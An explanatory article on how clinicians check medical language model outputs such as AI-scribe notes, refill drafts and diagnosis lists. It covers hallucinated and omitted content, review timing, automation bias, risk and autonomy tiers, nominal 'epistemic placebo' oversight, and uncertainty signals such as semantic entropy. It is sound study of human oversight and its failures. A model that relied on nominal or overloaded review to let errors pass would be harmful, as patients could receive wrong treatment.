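# Clinician review of medical language model outputs, and how to match it to risk, task complexity and uncertainty

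## What does it mean for a clinician to check a model's output?

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program trained on large amounts of text to produce text in reply to an input. Hospitals and clinics now use these models to draft documents that doctors, nurses and pharmacists used to write themselves, and they usually ask a clinician to check the draft. This check can range from a doctor correcting every draft line by line before it is used to a pharmacist looking through one case in twenty at the end of the week. Both count as clinician review, but they protect patients to very different degrees. The choice between them depends on how much harm an error could do, how hard the task is, and whether anyone can tell a doubtful output from a sound one.

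### What the models write

Drafting visit notes is among the most widespread uses of medical language models in the United States. An AI scribe turns a recording of the conversation between doctor and patient into a draft note, which the doctor corrects and signs. A short draft might read: "Sore throat for three days, no fever. Takes metformin. Throat red, no pus. Fluids and paracetamol; return in a week if no better."

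Models also draft replies to patients. For example, a patient asks through the hospital's online portal whether ibuprofen is safe with her blood pressure tablets. The model drafts a short reply suggesting paracetamol instead, and her doctor edits and sends it.

For diagnosis, the output is typically a list of possible conditions. Hunton, The and Ilgen (2026), in *The arc of uncertainty across clinicians' interactions with AI*, imagine a trainee in an emergency department whose young patient has had weeks of recurrent fevers, joint pains that move about and a rash that comes and goes. A model might list rheumatic fever, lupus, Still's disease and an infection of the heart valves, and suggest tests to tell them apart. *The 5R's of large language model‐assisted diagnosis*, a framework for hospital doctors, leaves the decision and the responsibility for it with the physician.

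A prescription renewal can be as short as "Lisinopril 10 mg, one tablet daily, 90 tablets", but it leads directly to treatment, because the patient gets the drug once a pharmacy receives it. Utah already has a programme that lets AI models issue refills.

### Invention and omission

Errors in these texts come in two basic kinds. An invention, which researchers usually call a hallucination, is a statement with no basis in the visit or the record. An omission is a fact that should be in the text but is missing.

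A record of a physical examination that never took place is clearly invented. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, and two of the products recorded physical examinations for telephone calls. In one call, the clinician said that an examination would normally happen at that point but couldn't, yet the note included an examination section describing the rash.

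Both kinds of error appeared when Ontario's procurement agency gave 20 vendors the same two simulated recordings, a test described in the Office of the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026). Nine of the 20 systems added things nobody had mentioned, such as a referral for therapy or the finding "no masses found". Seventeen left out key details of the patient's mental health in at least one of the two notes. Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. Some researchers count such distortions of real information separately. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* reports another distortion, in which a chart summary described a patient's narrowed aortic valve as "severe" when the disease was "moderate". For the person checking, a distortion is much like an invention,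 because the wrong word is on the page for the reader to check.

When a fact is missing, the reader has no statement to compare with the source, so they have to work out what the text should have contained, from memory or from the recording, and then notice the gap. Sorin and Klang (2026), in *AI Scribe Safety*, point out that omissions continue to cause problems after the doctor signs the note. If the note leaves out a patient's breathlessness, the next clinician may never learn that it came up, and later notes, referrals and AI summaries will repeat the gap.

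Automated checkers detect added or altered facts more reliably than omissions. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) put one error into each of a set of accurate notes and had other language models score both versions. Across eight checker designs, the version with the error got the lower score 79% to 94% of the time when a fact had been added or altered, but only 50% to 63% of the time when something had been deleted. Chance is 50%. The result doesn't transfer directly to physicians, who caught omissions about as often as factual errors in an earlier planted-error experiment that Fox and colleagues cite. One likely reason is that a physician already knows what a note on a given complaint should contain.

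At the University of California, Davis, 31 physicians tried an AI scribe in the summer of 2024 and graded 356 of their own draft notes. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, report omissions in 18% of the notes, inventions in 11.5%, and real remarks misplaced or attributed to the wrong person in 9.3% (in one, a spouse's anxiety medication became the patient's). Information counted as omitted if the physician would have included it when writing alone, which is a personal standard. In a South Korean simulation, Song, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, found omissions in six of 50 drafts. Six physicians had also written notes by hand for those six cases, and 21 of the 36 handwritten notes were missing the same item.

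So any error rate depends on who is counting and how strictly. In *One note in three*, Fox and colleagues had a model review the same candidate errors twice, changing only how strict the instruction was. The model upheld 9.3% of them under the strict instruction and 79% under the lenient one.

### When the check happens

Forms of checking differ mainly in when they happen, and an invented case shows the effect of timing. A woman of 61 who takes lisinopril for high blood pressure asks for a refill. The model drafts the renewal above, but the draft doesn't mention last week's blood test, which put her potassium at 5.9, well above normal. Lisinopril can raise potassium further, and high potassium can disturb the heart's rhythm. A doctor who knew of the result would probably repeat the test and reconsider the drug.

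Under live supervision, a clinician watches the model work and can step in. For example, a pharmacist following the conversation on a screen might see that the model has asked about dizziness and cough but not about blood tests, and look up the results. This is the closest form of checking and the hardest to staff, because each conversation needs its own clinician.

Review before release, often called "human in the loop", holds the model's finished output until a clinician has checked it. A doctor must approve, change or reject the renewal before anything reaches the pharmacy. Whether she stops this one depends on whether she opens the laboratory results, because the draft itself looks normal.

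With review after release ("human on the loop"), the pharmacy receives the renewal at once and a doctor reads it later, perhaps the next morning. By then the patient may have collected her tablets. If the renewal was a mistake, a phone call can still correct it, and a day's delay probably does limited damage for a drug she was already taking. The same delay could do much more harm with a large single dose of a dangerous drug. In *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026) judge this kind of review by whether reviewers find errors while there is still time to correct them.

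In a sampling audit, a clinician reviews only a fraction of outputs, after they have been released. Suppose the clinic issues 2,000 renewals a month and a pharmacist checks 100 picked at random. The woman's renewal has a one in twenty chance of being checked. If the pharmacist finds three bad renewals, the best estimate for the month is 60, of which the audit would miss 57. Because the sample is small, the true total could be anywhere from about a dozen to about 170. The audit gives her little protection, but the clinic can use it to decide whether to keep using the model this way.

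Escalation means that the system hands a case to a clinician when a rule or a sign of uncertainty triggers it. For example, a rule might hold any lisinopril renewal where the latest potassium is above 5.5. That rule would stop this renewal if the result is in the field it checks. If the result arrived as a scanned letter from another hospital, the rule finds no potassium value and the renewal goes through. Poursoltan and colleagues propose that hospitals settle their escalation criteria before automating a task, perhaps during a period of review after release.

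A service can combine these forms, for instance by escalating some renewals and auditing a sample of the rest. The right mix depends on the task's risk tier (how much harm an error could do) and the system's autonomy level (how far it may act without case-by-case approval). Poursoltan and colleagues write that review before release may remain the right arrangement for many uses permanently.

### Reviewing a case, monitoring a system, answering for it

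People use the word "oversight" for case review, monitoring and responsibility. Reviewing a case means checking whether this renewal is right for this woman. Monitoring means tracking how the system behaves over weeks and months, such as how often clinicians override it or whether it does worse for some groups of patients. Responsibility is about who is accountable when something goes wrong.

Clinicians can review individual cases well while the hospital monitors the model poorly. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that uses one model to summarise hospital stays, write visit notes and produce discharge instructions. The model occasionally leaves out a fact, and a doctor who notices adds it and moves on. The omissions are too rare in any one task to form a pattern. Only after someone pools the reports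 from all three tasks does it become clear that the model drops facts when its input exceeds a certain length. The hospital then shortens the inputs, and the model's output improves in all three tasks.

Kellogg and colleagues call this capability-based monitoring because it follows an ability that several tasks share, here summarising. Task-based monitoring follows each task separately, which suited older systems. A model built only to predict sepsis and trained on one hospital's patients tends to get worse as the patients change, so hospitals learned to monitor each model at its one task. A general language model has no single task or patient population, and a weakness in one of its abilities can appear wherever staff use that ability. Kellogg and colleagues argue for their proposal with a worked example but have not tested it in a hospital. They also expect that very high-risk uses will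 still need human oversight and their own monitoring.

Monitoring often relies on records left by case review, such as counts of doctors' edits, and these are easy to misread. Poursoltan and colleagues warn that edit counts alone can't show whether doctors change little because the drafts are good or because they have stopped reading closely. The clinician's version can also be wrong. Poursoltan and colleagues cite a study of models that extracted quality measures from hospital records, in which human error accounted for nearly half of the disagreements between model and staff.

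A clinician can be formally responsible for a model's output without checking it. In Ontario, doctors received guidelines telling them to review scribe notes, but the software did not require them to confirm that they had. Toro-Tobon (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, objects that the usual arrangement moves responsibility for a product's safety from its developers to doctors who are already short of time and attention. In a commentary that Duke Health's *Comment* summarises, Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen say that for the role to be meaningful, a clinician would need knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and a practical way to intervene.

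### Catch rate, automation bias and calibration

The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer notices and corrects. If 50 notes in a batch contain an error and the doctor fixes 40 of them, her catch rate is 80%. In a study by Song and colleagues, one of 50 drafts recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Six physicians edited that draft, and all but the least experienced removed the false entry, so the catch rate was five in six. Because this rate comes from a single error, it is a poor guide to how often reviewers catch others. Catch rates are hard to measure in ordinary practice because the edits don't show which errors a reviewer missed. To measure them, somebody has to plant errors beforehand or check the same notes again independently.

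Automation bias, first described in aviation, is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion without enough scrutiny, even when other evidence contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, recounts an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms. They had the images in front of them throughout, alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. It is reasonable to worry that fluent text misleads clinicians more than a bare score does, but the studies in the review did not test this directly.

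The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes a related effect called vigilance decrement, in which people watching a system that rarely errs grow less alert and miss the few errors it makes. Reviewers may therefore catch a smaller share of a model's errors as the model improves.

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy. Suppose a model marks 200 renewals as 90% certain. If it is well calibrated, about 180 are right. If only 140 are right, a clinic that approved all 200 unread would expect 20 bad renewals and get 60. Hunton and colleagues note that language models tend to sound confident even when their internal certainty is low, so a reader can't tell from the wording how certain the model is.

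### The cost of checking

Hospitals adopt these tools largely to save clinicians' time, but checking the output reduces the saving. In the simulation by Song and colleagues, the median time to complete a discharge note fell from 69.5 seconds by hand to 32 seconds with a draft to edit. Another forty seconds spent going back to the patient's record would use up that saving. The margin is smaller for replies to patients. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports a New York University study in which drafts saved clinicians about 20 seconds a reply, which reviewing and editing may offset. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that researchers there analysed 146,000 portal conversations and concluded that physicians may spend longer correcting a draft than writing the message themselves.

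Light checking can miss serious errors. In the Davis pilot, 5.3% of the graded notes contained an error that the physician rated as a serious risk to the patient if left in. At that rate, a doctor who sees twenty patients a day would sign about one such note daily unless she caught the error. Some physicians may not have checked very closely. Of the 960 notes for which the vendor could supply editing data, physicians signed 143 without changing a word. Many of those were probably fine, since two thirds of the graded notes had no errors. But a doctor can't tell which of her twenty notes contains the serious error without reading them all closely, which uses up much of the time the scribe saved her.

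## How should risk and task complexity set the level of review?

A clinic that can't closely review every output has to choose which ones to review closely. Most published advice recommends stricter checks for riskier tasks. This is sensible, but risk combines several quantities that can move in opposite directions, and a risky task isn't always difficult.

### What makes an output risky

The drug warfarin slows blood clotting. Patients who take it have regular blood tests, and a clinician adjusts the dose to keep the result within a target range. Too high a dose can cause a fatal bleed, and too low can cause a stroke by letting a clot form. Suppose a model reads the latest result and proposes a new dose.

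The risk of using that proposal depends on how likely it is to be wrong, how severe the harm would be, and whether the harm could be reversed. A doctor can lower the dose again and give vitamin K to counter the drug, but nobody can undo a bleed into the brain. The risk also depends on whether someone would catch the mistake in time. A blood test the following week will reveal many wrong doses before they do damage, unless the patient misses the test.

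Liu and Liu (2026), in *Governing Embodied AI in Clinical Care*, group several of these under "recoverability", which covers whether people can detect a failure, interrupt it, reverse it or compensate for it clinically, and limit its consequences. They wrote about machines that act on the body, such as equipment that repositions a patient, but the same questions apply to software that recommends a dose. Limiting consequences is especially important for software, because one fault can produce the same wrong dose for hundreds of patients before the first shows signs of harm. Liu and Liu argue that good performance is necessary but not sufficient for letting a machine act, and that its authority should also depend on how recoverable its plausible failures are.

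### Hard tasks and dangerous tasks

A task is more complex when it requires more inference, has more missing information or involves more competing considerations. A routine warfarin adjustment is dangerous, but it is simple by this measure because the clinician compares one number with a target range and moves the dose up or down a little.

A long literature summary is usually a complex task but a low-risk one. Suppose a doctor preparing a talk asks a model to summarise forty trials of treatments for back pain. The trials enrolled different patients, measured different outcomes and reached conflicting results. The model will quite likely misstate something, but the error will probably not harm any patient.

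The level of review should depend on what the reader will do with the output. *A pragmatic risk-stratified framework for using large language models in intensive care* (Devanand, Verghese and colleagues, 2026) puts exam preparation in its lowest tier, and teaching about procedures that trainees are meeting on the ward one tier higher. A trainee who learns a wrong resuscitation sequence from a model might use it in an emergency.

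Some tasks are both complex and high-risk. *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* (Pan, Liu and Liu, 2026) describes a model that drafts a chemotherapy dose for a patient whose kidneys are failing. The draft looks plausible, but it may not reflect the hospital's protocol, recent dose changes or the trend in the blood tests, so a reviewer can't verify it by checking one number.

### When a review is worth its cost

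A simple rule for deciding whether to review an output uses four quantities. Let *p* be the probability that the output is wrong, *s* the share of wrong outputs that review catches, *c* the cost of one review, and *H* the average harm, in dollars, from a wrong output that gets through. This average includes errors that are caught later, before they do damage. For example, if the next blood test exposes four in five wrong warfarin doses before they do any damage, and each of the rest costs $100,000 in treatment and injury, then *H* is $20,000.

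Without review, the expected harm per output is *pH*. With review, only the errors that the clinician misses do harm, so the expected total is *p*(1 − *s*)*H* + *c*. Review pays when the second amount is smaller than the first, which simplifies to:

*p* × *s* × *H* > *c*

The left side is the average harm that a review prevents. The numbers below are illustrative, not measured. They assume that a clinician costs 120 dollars an hour and that a review takes two minutes in the first two rows and half an hour in the last two.

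| Output | *p* | *s* | *H* | Harm prevented (*psH*) | Cost of review (*c*) | Harm remaining after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine message to a patient | 0.05 | 0.6 | 50 | 1.50 | 4 | 1 |
| Warfarin dose change | 0.01 | 0.6 | 20,000 | 120 | 4 | 80 |
| Literature summary for a talk | 0.4 | 0.3 | 20 | 2.40 | 60 | 5.60 |
| Chemotherapy dose, failing kidneys | 0.2 | 0.3 | 50,000 | 3,000 | 60 | 7,000 |

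By this test, reviewing the message is not worthwhile, even though the message is five times as likely to be wrong as the warfarin dose. It would be worthwhile if the doctor could check the message in under 45 seconds and still catch the same share of errors. Reviewing the warfarin dose would still be worthwhile if the model made only one mistake in 2,500 doses, or if the clinician caught only one error in 40.

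Task complexity tends to raise *p*, which favours review, but it also makes errors harder to spot and checking slower, which count against review. So a clinic can't use difficulty alone to decide whether to review a task.

The chemotherapy row easily passes the test, but review still leaves $7,000 of expected harm per case because the reviewer misses most of the errors. A review can therefore be well worth doing and still leave the task too dangerous to give to a model. Pan and colleagues keep chemotherapy dosing with the physician for similar reasons. In their scheme, the model may supply information or options, but the physician must make the judgement and attest to it.

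The same arithmetic can help decide how closely to review an output. A second, independent check that raised the catch rate for warfarin errors from 0.6 to 0.8 would prevent another 40 dollars of harm per dose, so it would be worth doing if it cost less than that. The rule is limited because it assumes that a reviewer never makes a correct output worse, requires a dollar value for a stroke, and leaves out what a clinic learns about the model by checking its outputs. A clinic might reasonably audit a sample of its routine messages just to learn about the model.

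### Four ways to sort the tasks

Hospitals rarely know *p*, *s* or *H* for a new tool, so the published schemes use categories. Some group uses by risk tier, and others by autonomy level.

*Self-regulating the use of large language models in clinical practice* (Mohammad, Jimenez-Solem and colleagues, 2026) proposes four risk tiers. Low-risk uses include scheduling appointments and giving general explanations of a disease, and a person signs off on whatever leaves the hospital. Moderate-risk uses include drafting notes and summarizing records or guidelines, and a clinician must review and confirm each output before it is used in care.

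The high-risk tier covers individual treatment suggestions, discharge summaries and automated replies to patients about care plans. It requires formal clinical validation, approval from several disciplines, continuous monitoring and control over model updates. The critical tier includes autonomous prescribing and diagnosis, which are strongly discouraged in routine care without regulatory approval, safety trials, explicit consent arrangements and a person who can override the system in real time. Most of the requirements added above the moderate tier concern the hospital and the product. There is much less detail on how a clinician should read a high-risk output differently from a moderate-risk one.

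*From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) sorts systems by how much authority they have. At level A0 a system gives information, and at A1 it gives advice. At A2 it prepares an action, such as a drug order, that is ready for release once a clinician explicitly approves it for that case. At A3 it acts within set limits without case-by-case approval, and at A4 it manages care adaptively.

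Two boundaries matter most for review. The first is between A1 and A2, where the output becomes executable. A doctor who receives advice at A1 still has to write the order herself, which is slow but gives her a moment to think, while at A2 she only has to approve a prepared order. The second is between A2 and A3, where clinicians stop reviewing outputs before release. Liu and Liu classify a task together with its action in a particular workflow, so one product can sit at several levels. They also treat greater autonomy as optional, and A1 or A2 may remain the right level for a given use.

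Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy*, use four levels to decide what evidence a system needs. L0 systems explain medical concepts in general terms, and L1 systems extract and combine information. Evaluators should mainly test whether the output of both is faithful to the facts. L2 systems give advice about a particular patient, so evaluators should also test calibration. L3 systems draft orders or messages and queue them for a clinician's sign-off, so evaluators should also check whether every order and setting matches what the clinician intended. L3 is the highest level and roughly matches Liu and Liu's A2, although Ye and colleagues expect later systems to carry out some pre-approved, low-risk steps alone.

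The oldest scheme predates medical language models. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, published it in *Software as a Medical Device* (2014). It assigns software a category from I to IV based on the patient's situation (critical, serious or non-serious) and the purpose of the information the software provides (to treat or diagnose, to drive clinical management, or to inform it). In the version on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) website, software for a critical situation falls in category IV if it treats or diagnoses, III if it drives management and II if it informs management.

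IMDRF meant the grid as a shared vocabulary for regulators, and its categories don't by themselves prescribe any form of clinician review. Other features, such as whether users can see the software's inputs, don't change the category. One provision does bear on review, because it counts software as critical if lay people use it in a serious situation without specialist support. IMDRF's later *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025) supplements the grid and identifies varying degrees of autonomy as a source of risk particular to software.

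### The same three tasks under each scheme

Suppose a model drafts a warfarin order, a summary of forty trials, and a reply to a patient who asks whether to fast before a blood test. A clinician must approve the order and the reply before release. None of the four sources classifies these exact tasks, so these review levels are based on the sources' definitions and closest examples.

| Task | Risk tier | Autonomy, A0 to A4 | Survey level, L0 to L3 | Device grid, I to IV |
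|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply about fasting | Low as general information, high as a reply about a care plan | A2 | L3 | I, if it is a medical device at all |
| Warfarin order | High | A2 | L3 | III, if the situation is critical |
| Summary of trials | Low or moderate | A0 | L0 or L1 | I for back pain, II for a critical illness |

The fasting reply and the warfarin order are at the same level on both autonomy scales because a clinician must approve each one. A clinic that used only those scales would have no reason to read the order more carefully than the reply. The risk tiers and the device grid can separate the two because they account for harm.

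If the clinic dropped the approval step, the warfarin order would move to the critical tier, A3 and category IV, and would fall outside the range of the survey's scale. The fasting reply would also move to A3. A clinic needs to measure autonomy and potential harm separately, because autonomy shows whether a clinician sees the case before anything happens, and potential harm shows how much depends on that review. None of the four schemes sorts tasks by how often reviewers catch errors or by what the review costs, although both can change how much review a task needs.

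Experts also disagree about where to place ordinary documents. Devanand and colleagues put discharge summaries in their lowest tier because they consider errors there easy to spot and reverse, while Mohammad and colleagues put them in their second highest. Omissions are hard to spot, which favours the stricter placement.

Risk ratings also differ for summaries of patient records. Mohammad and colleagues rate them as moderate risk, while *Applications of large language models in tumor boards*, a review of models in cancer case meetings, treats case summaries as low-risk administrative work. Pan and colleagues class summaries of medication history as low-risk and easy to verify, though they tell the clinician to check for omissions. Their own opening example is a fluent summary for a breathless patient that leaves out a recent medication change.

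The schemes also use the same labels for different things. In the intensive-care framework, Tier 3 covers drug dosing and ventilator settings, which Devanand and colleagues would keep out of routine use. In Pan and colleagues' scheme, Tier 3 covers follow-up reminders that may run within preset rules, and the forbidden tasks are in Tier 0. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* uses L0 for tools with no autonomy, such as an X-ray that a dentist reads unaided, while in the survey L0 includes a chatbot that answers health questions. A hospital policy that uses "Tier 3" or "L0" therefore has to name the scheme.

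### What the tiers rest on

These schemes are expert proposals, and none comes with evidence that patients do better when a hospital follows it. Mohammad and colleagues published theirs as a comment. Six authors developed the intensive-care tiers through rounds of discussion and call them hypothesis-generating. Liu and Liu write that independent researchers still have to test whether people classify tasks consistently, whether hospitals can manage the burden, and how care is affected. Liu and Liu are also Pan's two co-authors, so the similarities between those frameworks are not independent support for either.

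A hospital could easily test agreement between raters by asking ten clinicians to place the same twenty uses in tiers and counting how often their choices match. Given the published split over discharge summaries, they would probably not match every time, and one clinic might review a use line by line while another only glances at it.

*A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* argues more broadly that existing frameworks don't clearly define how oversight should grow with autonomy or what level of review remains meaningful. Bruce (2026), in *AMA*, reports that the American Medical Association wants AI agents to earn clinical authority through evidence. The tiers that would determine how much authority an agent gets are not yet supported by such evidence themselves.

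A more practical problem is that one tier covers many different cases. Suppose 1,000 routine messages have an average *H* of about 50 dollars. An error would cost 10 dollars in 990 of them and 4,000 dollars in the other ten, where a patient asks about parking and adds that her chest has felt tight since lunch. With the earlier error and catch rates, reviewing all 1,000 messages costs 4,000 dollars and prevents about 1,500 dollars of harm. Reviewing only the ten costs 40 dollars and prevents 1,200 dollars of harm. The average is enough to show that reviewing every message costs more than it saves, but not that a doctor should read those ten.

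Some researchers therefore want to set the level of review case by case. Jia, Evans and colleagues (2025), in *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare*, propose letting a system act alone on a defined subset of patients' cases and only support clinicians on the rest. Pan and colleagues assign each task a tier of review, then tighten it if the patient is unstable, the data are incomplete, the case falls outside what the hospital has validated, or an error would be hard to reverse. They also tighten review for decisions that bias could distort, such as who gets treated first. A doctor looking at a single patient can seldom see such bias, so they want the hospital to use its own audits to decide when these decisions need more review.

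Ye and colleagues argue that a system should act only where it can meet a target level of risk. They prefer a system that handles a fifth of tasks with 99% accuracy to one that handles four fifths with 80% accuracy. Out of 1,000 tasks, the first would get two of its 200 wrong and the second 160 of its 800, with nothing to mark which ones. The first also leaves clinicians four times as many tasks, so the preference is easiest to defend where errors have serious consequences. All of these proposals need a signal that identifies doubtful or dangerous cases, and these can be easy to miss, as when a woman mentions her chest at the end of a question about parking.

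### Oversight on paper

A hospital can promise "human oversight" of every model output instead of matching review to risk and complexity. *Governing Generative AI in Healthcare* (2026), an essay on who should answer for model outputs, calls some such promises "epistemic placebos". These create a documented appearance of oversight but lack at least one of four parts: a designated reviewer who knows the field, a set process with decision points, enforceable consequences for skipping it, and a record of what the reviewer did. The term doesn't apply to a hospital that has documented a gap and set a date for fixing it.

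Part of the criticism is that managers who believe they have dealt with oversight have less reason to pay for real oversight. An auditor can look for signs that oversight is lacking, such as no named reviewer, no record of decisions to accept, change or reject outputs, or no authority to override the system.

*Governing Generative AI in Healthcare* proposes four tiers of review based on the kind of statement the model makes. A clinician reviews a draft, such as a referral letter, before it goes out. A reminder, such as a note that a patient on long-term steroids is due a bone scan, needs a traceable source and a log of whether anyone acted on it. A suggested diagnosis needs independent validation and a written reason for accepting or rejecting it. A claim about evidence, such as that two drugs must not be combined, needs a citation to primary research and a formal audit by the institution.

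A hospital committee assigns the tier before deployment, but the tier can rise during use. If a letter-drafting tool starts a sentence with "This drug is contraindicated with", the stricter requirements apply to the whole interaction and the clinical team gets an alert. This helps when a tool shifts from drafting to advising, but much less when a wrong warfarin dose is copied into a referral letter, because the dose looks like any other line of the draft and triggers no alert.

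The essay presents the scheme as untested and suggests an experiment to test it. Researchers would randomly give clinicians either a generic statement about oversight or tier-specific instructions, then compare how many errors each group finds in simulated outputs.

The four working parts also leave out whether the reviewer has enough time. A hospital could name a qualified reviewer, write a procedure, punish lapses and log every decision while sending her 200 drafts an hour. She would catch almost no errors, so by the expected-harm rule her review would have almost no value. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), a draft Utah law would not count a review as meaningful if workload, lack of time or missing information kept the clinician from judging each output properly. It would also exclude arrangements in which the output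 goes ahead unless the clinician stops it.

For clinics with few staff, *Governing Generative AI in Healthcare* would accept a log that records only "reviewed" or "not reviewed" for each output. But the essay's own test is whether there is a record of what the reviewer decided, and an auditor who applied it might well conclude that such a log gives only the appearance of oversight.

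## Can a system tell which of its outputs need a clinician?

A system can flag doubtful outputs before they take effect by using the model's own uncertainty or a second program that checks the text against the patient's record. All such signals miss some errors, so their value depends on how many they miss and how much reading they save clinicians.

### What a signal is worth

In selective prediction, a system releases an output only when the model's confidence passes a threshold and sends the rest to a person. Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs, of which 80 are wrong, and the 200 least confident contain 50 of the errors. A clinician who reviews those 200 and catches 70% of the errors corrects 35 and misses 15. The other 30 errors are released without review, so 45 remain in total.

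If she read all 1,000 and still caught 70%, only 24 errors would remain. But she would have to read five times as much, and if the load cut her catch rate to 40%, 48 would remain, slightly more than if she had read a fifth of the outputs carefully.

| What the clinician reads | Outputs read | Catch rate | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random 200 | 200 | 70% | About 69 |
| The 200 least confident | 200 | 70% | 45 |
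| Everything, with enough time | 1,000 | 70% | 24 |
| Everything, overloaded | 1,000 | 40% | 48 |

Reviewing all 1,000 outputs leaves fewer errors than reviewing only 200 if clinicians still catch more than about 44% of the errors. At two minutes per output, 200 reviews take nearly seven hours and 1,000 take about 33 hours, so the choice depends heavily on staffing.

Moving the threshold changes both the workload and the risk. Ye and colleagues describe the risk-coverage curve, which plots the error rate among released outputs against the share of outputs the system releases. At one point on the curve in this example, the system releases 80% of its outputs, and 3.75% of those are wrong (30 of 800). If it released everything, 8% would be wrong.

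A confidence score estimates only the chance that an output is wrong (*p* in the expected-harm rule), so a clinic still has to assess separately how much harm an error could cause.

### Measuring the model's own uncertainty

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it computes a probability for every possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the chosen letter can serve as a confidence score. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* tested this on licensing exams from several countries. It measured the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Token probability had an AUC of 0.82 for GPT-4 and 0.87 for GPT-4o.

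Most clinical outputs are sentences, whose token probabilities are harder to interpret. A model may divide its probability between "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction", which mean the same thing. Each phrase then looks doubtful even if the model gives the diagnosis a high probability. Some vendors also withhold token probabilities. For this reason, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues had to leave OpenAI's reasoning models out of part of their experiments in *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026).

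Anyone can ask a model to state its confidence, even when its probabilities are hidden. Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions*, gave 12 models 1,965 multiple-choice questions and asked for a confidence score from 0 to 100% with each answer. The model generates this score as text, like the answer itself, so the score need not match the model's accuracy. *Mind the Gap* (2025), a comparison of uncertainty signals on clinical questions, found that larger models tended to give more reliable estimates, particularly when asked to state their confidence. A clinic would therefore have to check the calibration of each model it uses.

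Another approach is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. For multiple-choice questions, *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (2026) gives the standard formula. If *p* is the share of the repeated answers that chose a given option, the uncertainty is the entropy:

*H* = −Σ *p* ln *p*

The sum runs over all the options chosen. *H* is zero when every answer is the same and rises as the answers spread out.

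Free-text answers can also differ in wording but mean the same thing, so semantic entropy groups them by meaning before measuring their spread. Suppose we ask a model ten times for the most likely diagnosis for each of two patients with chest pain.

| | Ten answers | Entropy by wording | Entropy by meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| First patient | "Heart attack" 4, "myocardial infarction" 3, "MI" 3 | 1.09 | 0 |
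| Second patient | "Heart attack" 5, "pulmonary embolism" 3, "panic attack" 2 | 1.03 | 1.03 |

The first patient's diagnosis looks slightly more uncertain than the second's when the answers are compared by wording, even though all ten answers for the first patient name the same condition. When the answers are compared by meaning, only the second patient's diagnosis is in doubt.

To form the groups, a language model usually checks whether two answers imply each other. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), which established the method, weights each group by the model's token probabilities. It also offers a simpler version that counts the answers in each group, as in the table. On sentence-length answers, both versions predicted mistakes better than the entropy of the raw token sequences.

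*Hallucination Filtering in Radiology Vision-Language Models Using Discrete Semantic Entropy* (2025) describes how a hospital might use the simpler version. The system runs a clinician's question about a scan through the model 15 times, groups the answers, and withholds a response if the entropy is above a threshold. *Agentic AI-based Framework for Mitigating Premature Diagnostic Handoff and Silent Hallucination* (2026) applies the same idea to lists of possible diagnoses and sends high-entropy cases to a supervising program for review before the user sees them.

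Semantic entropy performed best overall in *Mind the Gap*, and it worked well even with the smallest model tested. It takes more computation because the model has to answer each question several times. The score also depends on how the software groups the answers. For example, "heart failure" and "worsening heart failure" could reasonably be one group or two. In *Embedding Semantic Entropy*, Raveendran and Baskarakurukkal (2026) group answers by the distance between numerical representations of their meaning, partly so that people can inspect the groups.

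Long documents are a bigger problem because, as *Beyond Semantic Entropy* (2025) explains, longer answers tend to fall into more groups. Ten drafts of a discharge summary will probably all differ somewhere, which puts each in its own group. The entropy is then ln 10, or 2.30, whether the drafts differ in a minor detail or in the main diagnosis. *Reverse Probing* (2026) found no existing uncertainty method aimed directly at clinical summaries, so it adapted eight general ones. For semantic entropy, it asked a model to explain each sentence of a summary ten times and measured how much the explanations varied.

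### Asking a second model

A model can give the same wrong answer every time, but a different model may expose the error. Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, used disagreement to decide which cases physicians should see. They were auditing MedCalc-Bench, a public test in which a model calculates a medical score, such as bleeding risk, from a patient's notes. GPT-4 had helped produce the original reference answers.

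The team had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro recalculate the 1,047 test answers without giving it the originals. They ran it five times on each case and kept an answer only when at least four runs agreed. Three physicians then calculated the scores for 50 cases in which the old and new answers differed most. The new answers matched the physicians' in 74% of these cases, and the old answers matched in 20%.

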